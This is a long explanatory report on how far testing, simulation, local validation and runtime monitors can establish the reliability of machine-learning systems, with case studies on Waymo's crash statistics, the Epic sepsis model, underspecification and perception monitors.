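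Testing can support more modest targets. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, acts only when the reactor needs to shut down. Each such occasion is called a demand, and the original target was at most one failure per 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, 99 percent confidence in that figure requires about 46,000 demands without a failure, and engineers ran a test of this size. But the test cases were not statistically representative of real demands, and experts judged that all the evidence supported only a target of one failure per 1,000 demands. A review of the wider plant found that this lower reliability was enough.

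### How conventional software avoids the problem

None of these results is specific to machine learning. The conventional software in an airliner has not passed a 342,000-year test either. Regulators accept it on evidence about how its developers built it, without a numerical failure rate. Littlewood quotes DO-178B, the 1992 edition of aviation's software guidelines, which says that the available methods of estimating such rates were not trustworthy enough.

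That evidence includes a reviewed design, traces to requirements and code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. If the tests never run a branch, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary but nobody has shown that it is sufficient. Civil aircraft have nevertheless had very good safety records, which suggests that competent engineers can often judge such software well. But Littlewood also cites the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where they misjudged it.

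Very small programs can instead be tested on every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) calculates that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program with three 8-bit inputs and three on-off flags, which has about 134 million possible inputs. Such testing requires a test oracle, an automatic way to decide whether each answer is correct. A pedestrian detector has too many possible inputs to test them all, and usually a person has to supply the right answers.

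Code coverage offers little help with a neural network. The program that runs the network is a short set of instructions for multiplying and adding, and a single image can exercise almost all of it. A good detector and a useless one can run on identical code and differ only in their parameter values. Researchers have proposed instead counting how many of the network's units the tests switch on. Goodloe considers high coverage of this kind easy to achieve but not very meaningful. Two well-chosen inputs might be enough to switch every unit in an ACAS Xu network both on and off, but they would test only two of its possible on-off patterns. A unit that stays off also does not indicate a missing requirement, because no requirement called for that unit.

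### What driverless miles can show

Road transport has a less demanding benchmark than aviation because the natural comparison is with human drivers. In a 2016 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the 275 million failure-free miles reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, so settling the question by test driving before deployment looked hopeless. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, notes that the RAND report cited neither of the 1993 papers.

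Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since reported that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving motorways out of the human figures and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95 percent figure implies about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

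While a fleet is growing, its crash rate matters more than its total number of crashes. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled, although crashes per mile had fallen.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the injury claim. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars at the time, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each incident description and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent below the human rate of 4.06 (95 percent confidence interval, 60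 to 75 percent). Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent.

The two analyses count injuries differently. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, partly because it adds an estimate for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.49. The rate for Waymo's vehicles is also higher in Waymo's analysis, at 0.67 compared with 0.28. But the percentage reductions are almost the same, which suggests that the result does not depend heavily on these choices.

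The next table applies the 3/n rule to each outcome. The benchmark for deaths comes from the 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted over 222 billion miles. The other benchmarks come from Waymo.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crash-free miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
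| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.022 | Not published separately | 136 million |

The evidence on injuries, including serious ones, is now strong for the places where Waymo has driven most, but it is weaker for individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have none about 15 percent of the time.

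Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a separate claim about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would have about six over 271 million miles. Having only three over that distance could easily be luck, and Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths. The RAND calculation of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

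A lower injury rate also doesn't mean the cars are safe in every respect. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure, and the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. The rate also comes mainly from cities with little snow. Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that an average can hide risk that has shifted to particular people, or negligent driving in particular situations.

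Even a perfect record over these miles would fall far short of showing that a system meets aviation's standard. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 per 11 million hours, nearly 300 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulation can provide many more hours of testing. At normal speed, 100,000 simulated aircraft would complete three billion hours in under four years, and faster simulators would need less time, so computing power is not the main obstacle. But a guarantee based on simulation also assumes that the simulator reproduces everything that could cause a failure, in realistic proportions. If a dangerous kind of glare occurs once in 10 million hours and the simulator omits it, no number of simulated hours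 can show that the real failure rate is below one in 10 million hours.

Simulation is more convincing when it starts from known events. Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about common causes of death, but reconstructing crashes between human drivers cannot reveal errors that only a learned model would make.

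Ordinary simulation also wastes most of its effort on uneventful cases. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a company that assesses industrial safety, describes a remedy called importance sampling. Testers first train a cheap statistical model to predict where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. They then run many more tests near that boundary than normal use would produce, and correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

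w(x) = (probability of situation x in normal use) ÷ (probability of x in the test plan).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of tests. Suppose a car ahead brakes dangerously hard on one trip in a million, and testers devote half of 10,000 simulated trips to this situation. Each failure there has a weight of 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the system fails 50 times, the estimate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10,000, or one failure in 100 million trips. Ordinary sampling would require about 100 million trips to produce one such failure.

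In simulated tests of a cruise control system and a small drone, DNV and its collaborators obtained tighter limits this way than with ordinary sampling. Like any simulation, the method requires a faithful simulator, but testers must also know how often each situation occurs in normal use. If hard braking is ten times as common as they think, the true failure rate is ten times their estimate.

Testing can also miss failures in conditions where nobody thought to look. As a precaution, DNV recommends drawing part of the sample from normal conditions. In the braking example, the other 5,000 trips would do this, but even if none of them failed, they would only show that the rate of unexpected failures was below about 3 in 5,000. Claiming a lower rate requires a reason to believe that the search found every dangerous region. That is plausible when a few numbers, such as speed and distance, describe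 the situation, but much less plausible for camera images.

### Counting evidence from before the test

The basic bound assumes no prior knowledge of the system. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that no company would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how far driving raises the confidence the company already has. Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior probability as evidence arrives, can answer this question.

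Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a system meets the limit of one failure per billion hours, and believe that otherwise it fails once per 10 million hours. They then observe 10 million hours without a failure. This would happen 99 percent of the time if the system just meets the limit, and 37 percent of the time if it does not. Their confidence rises to

(0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96 percent.

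Developers who start out 90 percent confident pass 95 percent after 10 million hours of testing instead of three billion, but they had most of that confidence before the test. If they had started at 50 percent, the same record would have raised their confidence to only about 73 percent. The shorter test therefore depends on the starting figure being justified. For conventional flight software, reviewed designs and traceability can help justify it. Developers of a perception model have much less evidence of this kind, so they have less reason to start at 90 percent.

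Littlewood describes a more promising way to use prior evidence, which is to give a complex main system a backup simple enough to prove correct. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 percent chance that the backup contains any fault, both fail together at most once in a million demands (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²). This assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup has a fault, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. Developers could apply the idea to a learned model, but only where a simple backup can do the job. A rule that stops a vehicle before a fixed barrier may be simple enough, but a second pedestrian detector would not be.

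### Why an update weakens the evidence

Test results and operating experience are evidence about the version of the software that produced them. Littlewood recommends treating critical software as a new program after every fix and counting only the failure-free time since then, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Engineers can often argue that a change to conventional software affects only one part, but they can rarely argue this about a retrained neural network, because retraining may alter every parameter.

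Waymo's totals combine all its software releases. The company says that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the data by release would weaken the statistics. Combined totals are reasonable for estimating the benefit of the service so far, but a passenger is riding with the current release. Waymo acknowledges that the safety of a new release is a separate question, which it addresses through its own review before deployment.

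How long a new release needs to build its own safety record depends on the outcome measured. A fleet driving five million miles a week could show within a week or two whether it still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It would need about three weeks without a serious injury to show that it has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and about half a year without a death to show the same for fatal crashes. The developer may well have issued another release by then. To count miles driven on earlier releases, the developer has to assume that the update made nothing important worse, and regulators who allow updates have to decide what evidence for that assumption they will accept.

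## Why does performance in testing fail to carry over into use?

A model can pass a large test and still do worse in use, and four mechanisms explain much of the gap. The model may rely on a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but not in practice. The population or equipment may change. The model may do badly for one group even though its average score is good. Finally, training may be able to produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere, a problem called underspecification. The history of one widely used hospital model illustrates the first three.

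### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical records software serves more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

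Researchers usually judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 50 percent. Epic reported an AUC of 76 to 83 percent for its model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the university published an external validation, which is a test by outsiders on patients the developer did not use. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients and found an AUC of 63 percent.

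The alerts were also poor. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total, and only 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also counted the 183 patients as a benefit. But a higher threshold would miss even more cases while reducing false alarms, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic had better support from a study of 11,500 patients, mentioned by Healthcare Innovation, which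 associated the system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A mediocre model can still help if it prompts staff to act sooner, although the association could have other causes.

Much of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset of each to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong under the definitions it used. The two teams had in effect tested different postconditions, and a model could satisfy Epic's by agreeing with doctors who already suspected sepsis.

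### Shortcuts in the data

A second Michigan study suggests that the model relied partly on what clinicians already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals. The AUC was 87 percent when the researchers included predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 62 percent when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only those made before a blood culture was ordered. The researchers suspect that tests and treatments in the record revealed the clinicians' suspicions to the model, which improves its score but comes too late to help.

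*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar case in dermatology. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Using the marks raises the network's score on an ordinary test, because the test photographs contain them too. The marks may also carry information that the doctor noticed but the photograph does not show, in which case the highest-scoring model has to use them. More photographs of the same kind would therefore not remove the problem.

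Developers can prevent a shortcut that they anticipate. The National Academies mention a system that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, and its developers could have added pictures of bears on grass to the training data. The National Academies list preventing, or at least detecting, unanticipated shortcuts as an open research problem. Some tools show which parts of an image influenced an answer, but a person has to examine the results, which takes a lot of work.

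### A changed population, machine or economy

Epic began revising the model in February 2021, before the Michigan validation appeared, and released the new version in August 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can also adjust its parameters using records of their own past patients.

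*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it in this way. Its AUC ranged from 82 to 92 percent, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the original. The AUC was still 80 to 90 percent when only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis were counted. The revision therefore largely fixed the original model's main fault, but the results still varied by site.

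| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 82% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 85% | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 92% | 20% | 20% |

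If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. Differences between the hospitals' patients probably account for much of the gap. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large centres that treat the most complex illnesses, where sepsis is harder to tell apart from a patient's other conditions. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern for the original model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, with worse performance where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Performance also depends on hospital routine, because the revised model gives unreliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one, which removed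 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

A change of equipment can also reduce performance. The National Academies describe a robot whose success at grasping objects drops sharply when the shape of its gripper changes. But performance does not always fall much in a new setting. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that a different sepsis model scored 81 percent in external validation.

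In finance, a change in the economy can make a model's predictions wrong even if the customers stay the same. Suppose a lender trains a credit model while unemployment is low, and the model predicts that 3 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default. The lender plans for 300 defaults, but if a recession doubles the true rate, it gets 600. The borrowers with the worst scores may still default most often, so the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers, could stay the same while the lender's losses double. A lender that tracks only the AUC would miss the problem, and even one that tracks the default rate would find out late, because defaults take months to appear. Fraud models have the added problem that criminals change their methods when a model starts to block them.

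### Averages that hide a weak group

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised Epic sepsis model without local adjustment on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model caught 62 percent of sepsis cases overall but only 35 percent (19 of 54) among patients under 34. That group has so few cases that it has little effect on the overall figure.

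Among patients over 69, the model caught 67 percent of sepsis cases but also flagged about a third of the patients who did not have sepsis. Its AUC for this group was 75 percent, compared with 86 percent overall and 87 percent for the youngest group. A lower threshold might be enough to help younger patients, because the model ranks them well. It ranks older patients less accurately, so changing the threshold for them would only trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse.

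Summarising a whole hospital stay in one number can also be misleading. The 86 percent figure uses each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, which leaves out any earlier false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues also judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC dropped to 62 percent, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated a common hospital practice of muting alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC dropped to 53 percent, because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been correct. These figures depend on the time window, but they are closer to the experience of nurses, who have to respond to individual alerts.

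### Underspecification

The fourth mechanism would remain even with better data and subgroup tests. D'Amour and colleagues showed in 2020 that models trained on the same data by the same method can fail in different ways that the usual test does not reveal. A shortcut in the data, by contrast, should affect every model trained on it in much the same way.

They trained a model many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the parameters' starting values. They confirmed that the copies did equally well on ordinary test data, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs altered in ways that matter in practice. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, and 30 of a larger one, BiT. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

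| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much in performance on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's rank on the ordinary test was only weakly related to its rank on the altered images, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the most robust copy.

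The team found similar effects in medicine. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera, though chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for ten copies of a skin model. Their accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one skin type, and the researchers called that result exploratory. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from mostly British data. A predictor's performance on other British people was only weakly related to its performance on people of other backgrounds (rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 is a perfect match).

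*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) later compared models across a wide range of accuracy and found that those with better scores on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. This is a reason for less pessimism, and it fits the earlier experiments, in which BiT beat ResNet-50 on every test in the table. A better test score is a good reason to prefer one kind of model to another, but it cannot help in choosing between copies with the same score. The relationship in that study was also weaker for images of tissue, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) showed that incorrect labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse it. Medical data often have incorrect labels, as the billing codes in the Epic case suggest.

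Because of underspecification, models that perform equally well in testing can give the same person different results. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests could distinguish only two models from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which members of a group disagreed ranged from 1.2 percent for one group of blood cell models to 50 percent for one group of breast ultrasound models. For patients whose images caused disagreement, the diagnosis depended partly on those starting values. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) raises the same concern about lending, where one model may refuse an applicant whom an equally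 accurate model would accept.

Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and sending a case to a doctor when the models disagree. They also found that larger networks disagreed less when the extra size made them more accurate. Neither using several models nor making them larger helps when all the models make the same mistake, which happened with some images. Seeds also complicate comparisons between products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that developers need stronger evidence to claim that one medical imaging model beats another once they allow for variation between seeds.

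### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls give a rough idea of how often AI products have problems after they reach the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 3.4 percent of the devices had a recall within a year of clearance. These first-year recalls made up 43.4 percent of the 182, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7).

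The link between recalls and missing validation is plausible but uncertain. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found recalls for 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. In their adjusted analysis, devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone, so many recalls may have little to do with the model's accuracy. Recalls can also understate how often performance fails to carry over into use, because a hospital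 that never compares a model's alerts with what happened to its patients has little reason to report a problem.

### Does local testing solve the problem?

One response is for every hospital, bank or vehicle operator to test a model on its own cases before using it, as Wong and colleagues recommend for the revised Epic model. Their results show that Michigan would have learned from a local test that it needed a much lower threshold than Emory, and how many false alarms to expect. Local testing can also reveal that a new camera or laboratory routine causes errors.

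But a local test can repeat the developer's mistakes. The original Epic model had AUCs of 87, 62 and 53 percent at the same hospitals, depending on the test method, and a team that chose the method that gave 87 percent would have approved the model. Local tests also give imprecise results for small groups. There were only 54 sepsis cases among patients under 34, so the true share that the model catches in that group could be anywhere from about 24 to 49 percent. Those 54 cases came from three Boston hospitals over 11 weeks, and a hospital with a tenth as many patients would need about two years to see that many.

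Local validation also takes time and skilled staff. Data collection for the four-system study lasted two months at Emory and more than 17 months in Oregon. Somebody has to decide which patients really had sepsis, and automatic rules for this do not fully match doctors' reviews of the records. The safest approach is to run the model silently, so that its alerts cannot influence the treatment that later serves as evidence of sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues could do this, but the hospitals in the four-system study already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not run both versions silently. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them themselves. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

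Even a careful local test applies to only one version of a model at one site during one period. Two hospitals that each adjust the Epic model to their own patients are no longer running the same model, so neither can rely on the other's results. The original model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients, so a hospital that opens a cancer unit has a specific reason to doubt its earlier test. If the hospital installs a retrained version, a matching score on the old test data would not show that the new model handles unfamiliar cases as the old one did.

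## What can a runtime monitor detect, and what does it miss?

Unlike a hospital's local test, which shows how a model performed on past patients, a runtime monitor checks the current case. It computes a score from what it observes and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Nobody knows the right answer at that moment, so the monitor has to look for signs that tend to accompany errors. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) calls these signs surrogates and notes that monitors for deep learning generally check them instead of the requirement itself.

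A monitor can check some requirements directly, without a surrogate. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a trading program whose exposure must stay under a limit in every five-minute window. A monitor can add up the orders and check this exactly, however the program chose them. It can check the hourly maximum on a pain pump the same way. Monitoring is much harder for a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian", because no simple instrument measures whether the model has met it.

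### What monitors watch

Operating conditions are the easiest thing to monitor. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. One of their monitors compares the aircraft's measured position and attitude with fixed limits from the operational design domain, such as being between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolling no more than 10 degrees either way. Such rules are short and explicit, so engineers can verify them thoroughly. Other conditions are harder to measure. The National Academies warn that if a vehicle relies on a learned model to recognise fog, that model's errors become errors in the monitor.

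Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data. In the landing study, a monitor computes four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. The researchers fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and set cut-offs at the extremes, for instance the outermost 1 percent. The monitor raises an alarm if any property of an image falls beyond its cut-off.

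Other monitors use the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible label and converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)).

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes the baseline method, which raises an alarm when the largest softmax proportion falls below a preset threshold. A variant called the energy score instead uses the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. Suppose one input gives two labels raw scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 12 and 10. Softmax gives the leading label 88 percent both times, because only the difference between the scores matters. The energy scores are 2.1 and 12.1, so a monitor could flag the first input for its unusually low score. Both methods miss errors that the network makes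 with high confidence.

A monitor can also read the values inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer for every runway that the network detected correctly in training, sorted them into groups and drew the smallest box around each group. A detection whose values fall outside every box raises an alarm. Leaving out incorrect detections keeps the boxes tight. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of leaving them out in 54 scenarios in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Doing so raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent and barely changed the share of alarms that were real.

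Finally, a monitor can check whether outputs are plausible over time. A real pedestrian does not vanish between two camera frames, so a detection that does is suspect. Engineers write these rules in a formal language with explicit thresholds for distance, confidence and time, and a program converts each rule into a monitor.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a perception model errs in 1 of every 10,000 frames. A monitor catches 95 percent of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the correct frames. In a million frames the model makes 100 errors, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 49,995 false alarms on the 999,900 correct frames. The share of alarms that are real is

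95 ÷ (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2 percent.

At ten frames per second, a 5 percent false-alarm rate produces a false alarm every two seconds on average, while a real error occurs about once every 17 minutes. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. This filters out false alarms well if they occur independently, but consecutive frames, like the 12 images in Pai's taxiing example, are not independent, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. The requirement also delays the reaction to real errors, and prevents it if the error lasts only a frame or two.

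Current monitors for missed objects can be much worse than the one in this example. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor on a detector that locates road users with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The monitor uses simple statistics of the detector's internal values, such as the mean and maximum, over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. In 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15 percent), the detector had missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the vehicle.

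| Errors caught | Correct frames with a false alarm | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At 95 percent detection, the monitor improves little on random alarms, which would be right 15 percent of the time. At 99 percent detection, every version raised an alarm on more than 90 percent of correct frames. Using four frames instead of one cut the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection from 82 to 76 percent. The detector's confidence alone did worse than chance. Frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains at least one object that the detector identifies with high confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend their monitor as one source of evidence among several, not as a standalone alarm.

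### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection assumes that a model is reliable on data like its training data and unreliable on anything else. Guérin and colleagues show that both parts of this assumption can fail. They gradually brightened images for a network that classifies small photographs. Its accuracy was 94 percent on the originals, 80 percent when they doubled the brightness factor, and 38 percent when they quadrupled it. A detector that accepts all the originals and rejects every image at the doubled setting misses the network's errors on 6 percent of the originals. At the doubled setting, it discards four correct answers for each error it stops.

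They then simulated a perfect detector, which always recognises whether an image comes from outside the original dataset, in 54 scenarios that combined 27 sets of outside images with two networks. When the outside images showed entirely new kinds of object, the network was always wrong about them, so the detector was right to reject them. But it still typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because those occurred on images from the original dataset. With altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

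The share of errors missed could be far higher in use, where new kinds of object may be rare. Suppose 1 input in 100 contains a new kind of object, and the model errs on all of these and on 5 percent of familiar inputs. A perfect novelty detector would miss 83 percent of the errors.

One alternative is to train the monitor on the model's errors. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for a network that detects people in photographs. The monitor combines the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. During training, it learns to produce matching summaries of the two when the detector has found everyone, and diverging summaries when it has missed someone. On ordinary photographs, its AUC for separating these cases was 93 percent. Three standard out-of-distribution detectors scored between 52 and 55 percent,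 where guessing would score 50.

With the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 percent without a monitor. Most of this gain seems to come from the labelled failures and the extra network, since a more conventional classifier with access to both reached 83.7 percent. The monitor helped less on six sets of unusual images, ranging from sketches to bad weather, where the average share of people found rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. On sketches, two of the three standard detectors did better than the monitor. Training on errors therefore works best for the kinds of error developers have already collected.

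### Can a detector learn what is unfamiliar?

Developers cannot easily collect examples of unfamiliar inputs. As the National Academies note, once a team finds examples of a new object, it usually trains the model on them, and the object is no longer new. A detector therefore has to learn what to reject from familiar data alone.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the best achievable performance as it receives more familiar examples, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a stated range. Ordinary classification can meet this standard without any restriction on the data, but detection cannot. They prove that detection fails to meet it when familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, and that it can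 fail even when they do not.

The same training data are consistent with many different divisions between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and no training example falls between 0.4 and 0.5. Familiar inputs may occur in that gap but be uncommon, or everything in the gap may be unfamiliar. The detector receives the same examples in both cases, so however it classifies 0.45, it will be wrong in one of them. More examples shrink the gaps, but they cannot remove the ambiguity if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close together.

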